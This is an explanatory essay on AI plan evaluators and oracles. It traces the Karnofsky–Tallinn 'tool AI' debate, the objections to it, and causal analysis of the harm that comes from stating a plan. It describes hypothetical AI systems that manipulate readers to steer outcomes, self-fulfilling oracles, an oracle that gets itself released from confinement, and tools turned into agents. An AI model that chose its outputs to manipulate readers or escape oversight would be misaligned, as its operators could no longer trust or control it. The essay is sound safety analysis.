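# AI plan evaluators that ignore the effects of stating a plan

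## What a hypothetical plan evaluator is and why people want one

A hypothetical plan evaluator is an AI system that ranks plans only by how good the predicted result would be if people carried them out in full. A user gives the system a goal. The system predicts the result of each of many plans, scores the results and displays the best plan, and people then decide what to do. Route planners such as Google Maps already work similarly. Since 2011, writers on AI safety have disagreed about whether a far more capable version, one that could plan a vaccination campaign or a peace settlement, would be a safe way to use a machine that plans better than its users.

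The proposal is related to an older idea, the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes oracles from genies, which fulfil wishes, and from sovereigns, which act in the world on a standing mandate. A tool AI, a term from Holden Karnofsky, reports plans instead of acting on them. Karnofsky was then helping to run GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. One of those charities was the Singularity Institute, a small research group that wanted to ensure that an AI acting on its own would have goals compatible with human welfare. Karnofsky asked why anyone would need to let the AI act at all. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed this question in a phone call and six weeks of emails. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who thought the institute's work important, took its side.

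### Karnofsky's loop

Karnofsky started from the idea that a computer that can calculate what the world would look like after different actions could just as well print the answer as act on it. His first sketch had two lines of code, one to predict the result of a hypothetical action and one to display the prediction. A few days later, on 18 May 2011, he sent Tallinn a fuller version, written as a loop:

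1. The program reads the user's request and builds a utility function from it, that is, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how well it meets the request. Karnofsky asked for no more than a human level of understanding here.
2. The program takes an action from a fixed list of all possible actions. A prediction function, working from a fixed body of data, computes the outcome of that action.
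3. The utility function scores the outcome.
4. If the score beats the best one so far, the program stores the action as the new leader. It then goes back to step 2 for the next action.
5. When the list runs out, the program hands the leading action to a report function, which breaks the action into its parts and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

With *a* for an action, *D* for the data, *f* for the prediction function and *U* for the utility function, steps 2 to 4 amount to this:

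best action = the *a* for which *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)) is highest

The formula does not include the report. It scores each action by its outcome, and step 5 starts only after the evaluator has chosen an action. Two wordings of the same plan, one sober and one stirring, get exactly the same score, so nothing in the calculation favours the wording more likely to persuade the user.

The loop is an idealisation, because no planner can go through every possible action. A real one would search with shortcuts and return a good plan among those it reached. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function would have to do something that existing people and computers could not. Tallinn replied that this was the function that worried him, and he later compared it to a rug with all the potential problems underneath.

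A year later, Karnofsky (2012) brought the proposal to a wider audience in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. The passage on tools, which soon had its own discussion page, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes tools and agents as each following two instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate effects and the next-best actions, while an agent executes the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose the summary over the execution wherever they can separate the two steps, which he believed was possible in nearly all existing software.

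He also distinguished his tool from the oracles the institute had discussed. Those oracles were agents with a goal of their own, either hostile and confined to a box or successfully designed to want to answer helpfully. A tool in his sense has no goal that its answers could serve. He wrote that Google Maps, for example, "has no reason to try to 'trick' me".

### A planner that scores its own words

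Designers face some pressure to include the report's effects in the score, because reporting a plan is harder than the last line of the loop suggests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, pointed out that a chess computer's full answer to "why this move?" is a search tree with billions of branches. A planner might also recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could check that the protein would fold as predicted. After taking enough answers on faith, users would ask for plans they could understand. The designers might then write that wish into the objective and have the program pick, from all possible explanations, the one with the best predicted effect on the user's beliefs. Each explanation would then be an action that the program chooses for its effect on the reader, which is what leaving the report out of the score is meant to prevent.

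Yudkowsky used an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks a program how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The program answers that there is no hope, that the patient will die soon, and that the report is 99.999 per cent reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, as the program predicted. By the program's measure, the answer was a complete success because the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

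The program in this story has two separate faults. The first is a bad utility function, which counts a dead patient as a cured one. A hypothetical plan evaluator could have the same fault and might then rank "the patient dies" first because death is easy to bring about, but the patient would read that recommendation and reject it. The second fault, which makes the case lethal, is that the program scores its text by what happens after the patient reads it. The program's answer contains no plan to carry out and works only by changing the reader's state of mind.

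Repairing the utility function would not remove the second fault. Suppose the program correctly values the patient's health, but the patient is careless about taking pills. An exaggerated account of the danger may then score higher than an accurate one, because it gets the patient to take them. Yudkowsky made the general point that a program that scores only how good the end result is may tell its user something false, so long as acting on the falsehood leads to that result. He added that a program that scores the user's happiness would favour persuading people to take drugs. Forecasting systems have a similar problem. A comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* describes an oracle that aims only to predict correctly and can model the effect of its own predictions. Such an oracle would tend to make self-fulfilling predictions, regardless of what they did to people.

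### Two objectives that sound alike

It is easy to switch from one design to the other without noticing. Stuart Armstrong, who has written a good deal about oracles, criticised Karnofsky's proposal in *Tools versus agents*, and two commenters on his post identified where the switch happens. The first took a tool AI to be an oracle that proposes plans. He reasoned that the consequences of producing a plan depend mostly on how the operators judge it, so their receptiveness is part of what makes a plan good, and the system might therefore produce misleading and seductive plans. The second objected that a tool only reports correctly which plans would give a high P, and does not try to produce output that makes P high.

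The first commenter replied that the answer depends on what P contains. If P includes the operators' response to seeing the plan, the effects of producing the plan count towards its score. Leaving their response out of P excludes those effects, but makes it harder to say what makes a plan good, since it is natural to judge plans by their consequences. The second commenter then distinguished a system that produces plans in order to maximise P from one that produces plans that would maximise P if someone implemented them.

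Only the latter system is a hypothetical plan evaluator. The former is an example of outcome-steering, which means choosing outputs because of the state of the world that their release would bring about. In symbols, let *m* be any text that the program could display and let *g* predict how the world will go once *m* is on the screen. The outcome-steering program makes this choice:

best text = the *m* for which *U*(*g*(*m*, *D*)) is highest

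The two formulas have the same shape, so a person who saw only the code of Karnofsky's loop could not tell which one it implements. A comment on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* makes this point in the notation of causal inference, where "do(X)" means "suppose that someone makes X happen". The prediction function might compute what follows from do(humans implement the action) or from do(this computation outputs the action), and it would have the same name in both cases. A designer who fitted it to records of what happened after earlier recommendations appeared could build the second kind while believing that he had built the first, because those records mix the merits of the plans with the reactions of the people who read them.

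Armstrong imagined a plan that consists of a long list of people to kill. An agent could simply start on it, but he argued that a tool could not even propose it, because the operators would grow suspicious after the second death and stop, so the plan would achieve nothing. He concluded that a tool can offer only plans that nobody will want to stop until it is too late. This is true of a system that predicts what its readers will do, but not of one that assumes its plans will be carried out in full. The second system assumes nobody stops, so the list keeps its high score and the system shows it to the operators, who can see that it calls for murder.

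The first commenter noticed that a program that allows for its readers' reactions would drop "kill all humans" from its output, because no operator would accept it. Its recommendations would therefore look more reasonable than those of a hypothetical plan evaluator with the same utility function. Yet the hypothetical evaluator's list would be more useful. Armstrong granted that a list full of horrors is worthwhile information, since designers can see from it that the utility function is wrong and correct it. This assumes that the operators understand what they are reading, and Armstrong thought that writing a fair summary was nearly the whole problem.

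### What the design offers

The main attraction is that people can find the tool's errors by inspecting its output. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong plan first. But he saw no reason to expect it to deliberately deceive the user, who could inspect the reasoning, change the request and run the program again, much as a driver asks for a route that avoids a certain road. He also suggested that researchers could use a tool to test a utility function safely before building it into an agent. Later proposals are meant to achieve the same separation by other means. One is the counterfactual oracle, whose score counts only when nobody reads its answer.

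Karnofsky told Tallinn that a tool would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to seize power than about the program itself. Tallinn worried that the tool could easily be turned into an agent. A short "master" program could query the predictor repeatedly and carry out each answer automatically. His example was a program that asks which data to send over the internet to strip the atmosphere of oxygen. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to normally take the form of tools, but developers have since built many agents, which supports Tallinn's concern.

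Karnofsky and Tallinn never settled their main disagreement. Near the end, Tallinn summarised what he took Karnofsky to believe: that the first AI to match people across the board would almost certainly be a tool of this kind, that it would have no side effects such as manipulative answers, and that nobody would use it to create another type of AI. Tallinn put the probability of all three being true below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent. Karnofsky said that this was not exactly his position but was close enough. Tallinn's figures are guesses about the three claims together, so they are a poor guide to each claim on its own. The loop does give a real assurance against manipulation, provided that the prediction function assumes the plan is carried out and the report function has no score of its own. That assurance covers the system's reasons for selecting a plan, but not the plan's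 effects once someone has read it.

### Four terms and a drive to the airport

Suppose a driver asks a route planner for the fastest way to the airport. Without an answer, she would take the motorway and arrive in 50 minutes. This is the silence baseline, the predicted course of events if the system releases nothing. It includes her drive, since she goes to the airport either way.

The planner finds a route through the back roads that takes 38 minutes. The execution value of a plan is how much better or worse the world is, compared with silence, if people carry the plan out as written. If time is all that matters, this route's execution value is a gain of 12 minutes. The baseline is the same for every route, so subtracting it does not change which route ranks first, but it matters when deciding whether to show a route at all. Karnofsky's loop always reports its top-ranked action, even if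 every action on the list would leave the user worse off than silence. Adding "do nothing" to the list only partly helps, because reading a report and then doing nothing is different from never receiving a report.

Uptake is what readers do with a plan. They may carry it out fully, partly or in altered form, or reject it. The driver might follow the back roads to the end. Or she might leave the motorway, lose her nerve at a narrow bridge, turn round and arrive after 65 minutes, 15 minutes later than if the planner had shown her nothing. The figure of 38 minutes would still be correct for the full back-road drive, which she did not make.

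A delivery effect is any change in the world caused by a reader receiving the text of a plan. The detour by the bridge is one. Another is the driver looking down at the screen and braking too late. A third is her discovering a quiet lane past a school and mentioning it to her colleagues, a dozen of whom then use it every morning. The last two can happen even if she rejects the route. In the patient's case, all the effects were delivery effects.

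For a drive to the airport, the gap between execution value and delivery effects is usually small, and a planner can ignore it with little harm. The gap could be very large for a plan that describes how to make a pathogen, or one that does good only if a whole government carries it out in full, and a hypothetical plan evaluator ignores it there too. This raises the questions of how much harm stating a plan can do when the system chose it only for the results of carrying it out, and whether designers can add a check on that harm without turning the system back into one that chooses its words for their effect on the world.

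## How the value of carrying out a plan differs from the value of stating it

Execution value and delivery value rest on different assumptions about the same plan. To calculate execution value for the driver on her way to the airport, the evaluator assumes that she drives the back roads to the end. Calculating delivery value means assuming only that the route appears on her screen. Both values compare the result with what would happen if she were given no route. The do-notation of causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect, distinguishes between such assumptions.

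### Setting a variable by force

The notation is central to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation. His causal models are lists of equations, one for each variable, showing how that variable depends on others and on chance. *External Validity* (2015) explains that to work out what follows from do(*X* = *x*), one replaces the equation for *X* with the constant *x* and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, this step deletes every arrow that points into *X*, as *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) describes.

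A causal model of the driver needs three variables: the text on her screen, the way she drives and her arrival time. The way she drives depends on the text, her habits and her nerve. Her arrival time depends on the way she drives, the traffic and, slightly, the text, because she may glance at the screen and brake late. The evaluator computes do(she drives the back roads), which removes the equation for her driving. Her nerve then has no effect, so the prediction leaves out the chance that she turns round at the narrow bridge. Releasing the route is do(the screen displays the route), which keeps the equation for her driving, so the prediction has to include that chance.

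With *U* for the utility function, *E* for the expected value, *p* for a plan and *m* for a text that states it, the two definitions are:

execution value = *E*[*U* | do(carry out *p*)] − *E*[*U* | do(release nothing)]

delivery value = *E*[*U* | do(release *m*)] − *E*[*U* | do(release nothing)]

Execution value is defined as if the plan were carried out without anyone having read the text. People can hardly carry out a plan they have not read, but Karnofsky's loop makes this assumption whenever it scores an action. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, found a similar gap in question-answering systems that learn from examples whose correct answers do not depend on the system's output. Once in use, such a system still acts as if its answers had no influence on the outcome, even if they do. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues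 (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also use the comparison between releasing and withholding for a safety filter.

### The parts of delivery value

Suppose, to begin with, that nobody would carry out the plan under silence. Once the text is out, the reader carries the plan out in full with probability *f*, carries it out partly or in altered form with probability *q*, or rejects it with the remaining probability, 1 − *f* − *q*. Delivery value is the average gain over these cases:

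delivery value = *f* · (gain if full) + *q* · (gain if partial) + (1 − *f* − *q*) · (gain if rejected)

Each gain has a part that comes from the reader's carrying out the plan and a part that comes from anything else the text does. The carrying out contributes V(full), the execution value, in the case of full uptake. It contributes V(partial), an average over all the ways of doing the plan incompletely, in the case of partial uptake, and nothing if the reader rejects the plan. Let *S* be the average of everything else over all three cases. Then:

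delivery value = *f* · V(full) + *q* · V(partial) + *S*

*S* therefore covers every effect that does not come from the intended reader carrying out the plan. It includes the driver's late braking and colleagues hearing about the quiet lane past the school. *S* can be large even if *f* and *q* are both zero.

The formula is true by definition, since *S* is whatever remains. It is useful because it lists what a hypothetical plan evaluator leaves out: *f*, *q*, V(partial) and *S*. V(full) should be the value for the readers who go through with the plan. If only experts attempt a difficult plan, it may work better for them than it would for the average reader, and a designer who uses the average figure includes the difference in *S*.

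Statisticians have long divided effects in a similar way. They distinguish the total effect of a cause from its indirect effect, which runs through some intermediate variable, and its direct effect, which does not. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) gave both a usable definition in models where effects do not simply add up. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) states the general rule: a total effect equals the effect along any chosen set of causal paths plus the effect along all the others. In the present case the total effect is the delivery value, the chosen paths run through the reader's carrying out the plan, and *S* is the effect along the rest. (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn effects along chosen paths into training objectives.)

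A total effect can be divided in more than one way, as *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) shows, and the choice matters whenever the text changes what the plan is worth. Suppose a safety agency plans to inspect a factory without warning. The inspection is worth 10 if nobody at the factory has read the plan, but only 2 if the text leaks, because the managers then hide the faults. A leak without an inspection changes nothing. If the text leaks and the agency inspects, the delivery value is 2, but we can assign 10 to the inspection and −8 to the leak, or 2 to the inspection and 0 to the leak. A hypothetical plan evaluator scores a world in which nobody has read the text, so to match its score, V(full) must be 10 and *S* must be −8.

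### When the two values agree

Subtracting delivery value from execution value gives the shortfall, the amount by which the evaluator's score overstates the good that a release will do:

shortfall = (1 − *f*) · V(full) − *q* · V(partial) − *S*

If uptake is complete, *f* is 1 and *q* is 0, so the first two terms are zero. If *S* is also zero, the shortfall is zero and the two values agree. They can also agree by coincidence, as when half the readers carry out a plan worth 100, the other half reject it, and *S* happens to be +50. A designer cannot count on such a coincidence, because the values agree for every V(full) and V(partial) only if uptake is complete and *S* is zero.

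One might expect a reader who follows half of a good plan to get about half of the benefit. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, give a small counterexample. A decision maker has a safe routine. An algorithm recommends a slightly better course that starts with an unfamiliar step, such as a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing. The course pays off only if she also does the right thing afterwards, and her habits at that point lead to a bad result. At each step she follows the recommendation with probability *θ* and her habits otherwise. With the authors' choice of discount rate, her routine is worth 0.50 and the recommended course 0.55. The return from recommending it is

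0.50 + *θ* · (*θ* − 0.95)

At *θ* = 0.5 this is 0.275, a little over half of what she would have had without advice. The recommendation does better than no advice only if she follows the algorithm more than 95 per cent of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that for any *θ* strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which the loss relative to the routine is arbitrarily large. They do not show how common such problems are.

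### Being assigned a treatment and taking it

Medical researchers and economists encounter the same two quantities in experiments where people do not do what they are assigned to do. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) sets out a framework for such cases. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of the assignment, whatever people then do, and it corresponds to delivery value. The effect of taking the treatment corresponds to execution value.

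*Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) illustrates the framework with an experiment by McDonald, Hiu and Tierney, who sent randomly selected doctors letters reminding them of the coming flu season and encouraging them to vaccinate their patients. Of the 2,861 patients in the data, an estimated 18.9 per cent would have had the vaccine with or without a letter, 69.2 per cent would have gone without it either way, and 11.9 per cent, called compliers, had it only if their doctor got a letter. The letters lowered the share of patients who went to hospital for flu-related reasons by an estimated 1.5 percentage points. Among the compliers, the vaccine lowered it by an estimated 12.5 points.

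Put into the formula for delivery value, *f* is 0.119 and V(full) is a reduction of 12.5 points. Patients either have the vaccine or do not, so *q* is zero. The product is about 1.5 points, the effect of the letters, and leaves nothing over for *S*. This is no evidence that *S* was zero, however, because the figure of 12.5 comes from dividing 1.5 by 0.119 on the assumption that it was. (Both estimates are also imprecise enough that the true effects could be zero.)

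This assumption, called the exclusion restriction, is that the assignment can affect the outcome only through the treatment. Imbens calls it the most critical and typically the most controversial assumption of the method. A doctor who got a letter might also have told patients to keep away from people with flu, including patients who were going to have the vaccine anyway. If such advice accounted for 0.5 of the 1.5 points, the vaccine's effect on the compliers would be about 8.4 points instead of 12.5.

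The Vietnam War draft lottery randomly decided which young American men had high priority for military service. Researchers have used it to estimate how service affected men's later lives, but a man who wanted to avoid the army could extend his education or leave the country, and either might change his career. In *Conscription and Military Service*, Wang and Flores-Lagunes (2018) concluded that the lottery probably raised imprisonment through channels other than service. Wang, Flores and Flores-Lagunes (2021) found no evidence of such channels for health in *The Effects of Vietnam-Era Military Service on the Long-Term Health of Veterans*. *S* can thus be close to zero for one outcome and far from zero for another, so a designer who checks only a few outcomes may miss the ones where the text does harm.

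Data alone also cannot settle whether the exclusion restriction holds. Researchers can test some of its implications, but Imbens notes that no test is sure to detect every violation, however large the sample. The design of an experiment can guarantee the restriction only in double-blind trials with a single dose and a placebo. A planner has no equivalent of such a trial. Patients can take a pill without knowing what is in it, but people have to understand a plan before they can carry it out, and what they understand can affect whatever else they do.

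### What a correct ranking needs

Karnofsky's loop uses its scores only to choose a plan, so the scores can be wrong as long as the best plan still comes first. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) makes this point about businesses. Suppose a firm wants to send an offer to every customer whose chance of buying would rise by at least one percentage point as a result. An error in the estimated effect matters only if it puts a customer on the wrong side of that threshold, so a model with larger errors can lead to better decisions than a model with smaller ones. *Causal Scoring* (Fernández-Loría and Loría, 2022) defines a condition called effect ordering, which holds when one case has a higher score than another exactly when it has a larger effect. Scores meet this condition in more situations than they equal the effects themselves.

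For plans, the condition is that execution value and delivery value rank them in the same order. Any two plans keep their order unless the one with the higher execution value has a shortfall that is larger by enough to erase its lead. Even large shortfalls do not change the ranking if they are equal. Suppose that readers carry out every plan in full with probability 0.5 and otherwise reject it, and that *S* is always −30. Plans with execution values of 100, 70 and 40 then have delivery values of 20, 5 and −10, so their order stays the same.

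Ranking the plans correctly is still not enough to decide whether to release any of them. Carrying out the plan worth 40 would do good, but stating it would do harm. The break-even point in this example is an execution value of 60, which can't be worked out from the evaluator's scores. Fernández-Loría and Loría describe the same difficulty, where a correct order guarantees that a right cut-off exists but may not show where it is.

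The ranking of plans is wrong once they differ enough in uptake or in *S*. For example, a hypothetical town wants protection from floods. Plan A is to rebuild an old dam. A half-rebuilt dam is weaker than the old one, and the text of the plan describes where a small explosive charge would breach it. Plan B is to raise the river banks. Raising only some of them still helps, and the text contains almost nothing that a saboteur could use.

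| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| V(full), the execution value | 100 | 70 |
| *f*, chance of full execution | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| V(partial) | −40 | 20 |
| *q*, chance of partial execution | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| *S* | −30 | −1 |
| Delivery value | 50 − 12 − 30 = 8 | 42 + 6 − 1 = 47 |

A hypothetical plan evaluator picks Plan A because carrying it out is worth 100, compared with 70 for Plan B. Releasing A is still better than silence, but it is worth 39 less than releasing B. This is because releasing A is worth 92 less than carrying it out, while the difference for B is 23.

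Multiplying each execution value by the chance of full execution would not have corrected the choice, because A would still lead by 50 to 42. Adding partial execution puts B ahead by 48 to 38, even without *S*. Counting *S* but not partial execution also puts B ahead, by 41 to 20. B would therefore still be the better plan to release if a designer only made a half-built dam as useful as half-raised banks, or only removed nearly all the sensitive details from the text. If the designer did both, A would lead by 55 to 47.

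The evaluator's search does nothing to keep shortfalls equal across plans, and there is some reason to expect them to differ. A plan whose high score comes from many interdependent steps is likely to do badly when readers skip a few of them.

### Publication, machine readers and things already known

The first step of some plans is to publish part of the plan itself. For example, when a health ministry asks how to get more people vaccinated, the best plan may start with an open letter written by the evaluator. The public reads the letter when the ministry carries out this plan, so the public's reaction belongs in V(full). *S* covers only what happens outside the plan, such as an official rejecting it and selling the draft to a newspaper, so the formula counts each effect once.

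The assurance against manipulation no longer fully holds, because the letter's wording is now part of the action. Two wordings are two different plans, and the evaluator will rank the one that gets more people vaccinated higher, whether or not it is true. Misleading the official still can't improve a plan's ranking, because the evaluator ignores the official's reaction to the recommendation, but misleading everyone else with the letter can. To prevent this, designers would have to exclude texts that the evaluator writes for the public from the actions it ranks.

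A plan that only a machine reads comes closest to meeting both conditions for agreement. Tallinn's "master" program, which carries out each answer automatically, has an *f* of nearly 1. With no human reader, nobody is frightened, misled or taught anything dangerous, so the evaluator's score is an almost exact estimate of what releasing the text will do. But if the utility function is wrong, this agreement offers little protection, because no person is there to notice that the plan is murderous. *S* may also not be exactly zero. Everitt and colleagues describe collections of AI services in which one service's output becomes another's input. A plan that reaches a second program with a different task, or stays in a log that an engineer reads a year later, has effects besides those of carrying it out.

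In the last case, the reader already knew the plan. If the driver takes the back roads every morning, her silence baseline is 38 minutes. The route's execution value for her is then zero, even though she follows it to the end, because she would have arrived just as early without the recommendation.

With many readers, *f* should be the chance that the text moves a reader who would not otherwise have followed the plan. Suppose that 20 of 100 drivers already take the back roads, that the planner's advice raises the number to 50, and that the route saves each driver 12 minutes, ignoring congestion. If all 100 took it, the average saving compared with silence would be 9.6 minutes, because 20 of them would have taken it anyway. Multiplying 9.6 by 0.5, the share who take the route after the advice, gives 4.8 minutes, which is too high. The advice moves only 30 drivers, so the true average gain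 is 3.6 minutes. Those 30 come from the 80 who would otherwise have taken the motorway, so the correct *f* is 0.375, and 0.375 times 9.6 is 3.6. Similarly, in the flu experiment, about 31 per cent of patients whose doctors got a letter had the vaccine, but the letters caused only 11.9 percentage points of that.

Advice can also discourage people from doing something they were about to do. Imbens has to assume that no patient would refuse the vaccine because of the letter, and thinks this is usually reasonable for reminders and incentives. The assumption is less safe for readers who distrust machines. Even a reader who already knew every step of a plan learns from seeing it on the screen that the evaluator ranked it above all the others it considered. That may be the only information missing for someone who has several dangerous ideas and no way to choose between them.

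## Why having no motive to influence readers does not prevent harm

Karnofsky's loop gives a plan no credit for what its text does to readers, so it has no reason to pick a text that manipulates them. For the same reason, it never marks a plan down because its text would hurt someone. The argument that this is a safety cost has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A hypothetical plan evaluator ranks plans by execution value.
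2. Stating a plan has effects other than those of carrying it out.
3. Some of these effects are harmful.
4. Nothing in the ranking counts against them.
5. The evaluator therefore does not avoid texts that do harm when people read them.

The conclusion is that the evaluator states the top-ranked plan even when stating it is harmful. This does not imply that the evaluator looks for harmful texts, or that many of its texts are harmful. How much this matters depends on how often the top-ranked plan is harmful to state.

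### Do the premises hold?

Karnofsky's loop is defined to rank by execution value, but a designer who trains a system on examples may not get one that ranks this way. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical records in which its own answers never changed what happened. They call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores its influence on the world. Such an oracle can give the same answers in training as one that exploits this influence, and the two differ only once people start reading their answers.

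Training on the results of plans that people adopted raises another problem. If a system is scored for accuracy only on the plan that people choose, it can gain by steering them towards a plan whose result is easy to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reports that Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a decision maker cannot in general rely on such predictions to find the best action. Chen and colleagues found a solution in 2011, but it requires the decision maker to choose at random, with some chance of taking every action, including terrible ones, and few people could commit to that. If either problem distorts the evaluator's ranking, readers are no safer, because the system then has a motive to influence them.

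Whether stating a plan has further effects depends on the plan. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) work out when publishing a forecast cannot make it wrong. In their example, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low, while a forecast of few cases leads them to do nothing, and cases rise. Neither forecast comes true, but a conditional forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it does. This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the decision on distancing. They prove that if one knows only which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist exactly when the action accounts for every causal connection between forecast and outcome.

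An execution value is a conditional forecast of this kind, since it gives the result if people carry out the plan. Directions to the airport come close to meeting the requirement, but the surprise factory inspection does not, because leaking the plan's text changes what the inspection achieves. Meeting the requirement ensures only that the forecast stays true. As Boeken and colleagues note, a forecast can be correct even when the outcome is undesirable.

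Because plans are ranked by execution value, nothing in the ranking counts against the harmful effects of stating a plan, except where publishing a text is itself part of the plan. Karnofsky relied on people to catch bad plans by inspecting them, but somebody has to read a text to inspect it, so inspection comes too late to prevent effects on the first reader.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

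In medicine, a prediction can harm patients even when nobody chose it for its effect. Doctors use statistical models to predict how patients will fare, and *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a model can predict well and still cause deaths. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the patients who do not benefit and turns away those who would.

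Suppose that 70 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, and that radiotherapy raises survival among patients with fast-growing tumours from 30 to 50 per cent. When the hospital treated everyone, the two groups' survival rates differed by 20 percentage points. Once it follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, the rates differ by 40 points. The model then separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, so its introduction would look like a success in a routine check of this ability.

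A calibration check would detect a mismatch if only 30 per cent of patients with a 50 per cent survival forecast survived. But it would also detect a mismatch if the model had saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed treatment in any way that matters, so it is useless for deciding on treatment. Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling prophecies also arose without extreme treatment effects. The researchers used no patient records, so their work shows that this can happen but not how often.

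*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital reserves this treatment for patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10 per cent, and the model puts patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant below that line. Their survival may then get worse because they no longer receive a treatment that could save them. If the technology improves and starts to work for these patients, nobody will find out, because none of them receive it.

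Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, lists four conditions for such a prophecy: credibility, employment, employment sensitivity and realization. Roughly, people believe the prediction and act on it, the outcome depends on whether they act on it, and the predicted outcome then occurs. The conditions do not include a motive in the person or system making the prediction.

A hypothetical plan evaluator would avoid the hospital's mistake because it would compare the results of treating and not treating each group, and would find that radiotherapy helps patients with fast-growing tumours. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a similar remedy, a model that predicts outcomes under each treatment. The medical cases therefore support the claim that a statement can do harm without a motive behind it, but they do not show that plan evaluators will do this particular harm.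 They also suggest how to measure delivery value. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best trial is one in which researchers give randomly selected caregivers access to the model and compare their patients with those of caregivers without access.

### The case for ignoring readers

A system that considers its effect on readers could do much more harm than one that ignores it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an expert whose forecast changes the probability of the event. Proper scoring rules, which give honest forecasts the best expected score when forecasts don't affect the event, can then reward the expert for manipulating the world.

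Rubi and Johannes give an example with two self-fulfilling forecasts. If an oracle announces an 80 per cent chance of some event, the chance becomes 80 per cent, and if it announces 30 per cent, the chance becomes 30 per cent. If the penalty is the squared error, it averages 0.16 for the 80 per cent forecast and 0.21 for the 30 per cent forecast. An oracle that minimises its penalty will therefore announce 80 per cent, whether or not anyone wants the event to happen. On a larger scale, they worry that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or a malign superintelligence is in control.

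A designer could reward good outcomes instead of accuracy, but would then have to define good outcomes precisely enough to trust the system with influence over people. Rubi and Johannes point out that people turn to oracles to avoid this problem. A consequence-blind system has no reason to influence people, so nobody has to define good influence.

A blind evaluator is also less likely than an outcome-steering search to release a rare, dangerous text. Suppose that one text in a million would persuade its reader to cause a catastrophe, and that the catastrophe scores well. An outcome-steering search through all million texts finds that text every time, but a blind evaluator releases it with a probability of one in a million if the danger is unrelated to the plan's execution value. Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument about their own predictor. The harms they consider require many coordinated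 errors. Predictors that make such errors are rare, and consequence-invariant training, which ignores the real-world effects of outputs, does not directly select for them.

Accidental harm should also be easier to correct. If operators ban a kind of text after an accident, a blind evaluator has no reason to look for a way around the ban.

This argument is convincing for manipulation, which requires carefully chosen text. It is much weaker for harms that are common, or that come with the qualities that make a plan good. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

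### Scoring an answer only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe an oracle that gains nothing by manipulating its readers. They assume the worst about it: it is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement. (Another of their designs restricts the oracle to a list of safe answers.) Their counterfactual oracle works in three steps:

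1. Someone asks for the future value of a quantity *F*, such as a company's profit, and the oracle gives an answer *o*.
2. With a small probability, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

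With *I* equal to 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and the squared error as the measure of accuracy, the rule is:

reward = −*I* · (*F* − *o*)²

The oracle gains nothing by persuading readers, because its reward is fixed at zero whenever anyone reads its answer. Its best answer is the silence baseline, *E*[*F* | erasure], which is the expected value of *F* if nobody reads the answer. The oracle therefore forecasts a plan's results only if people would carry out the plan without having read the answer. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if people still test the treatment after an erasure.

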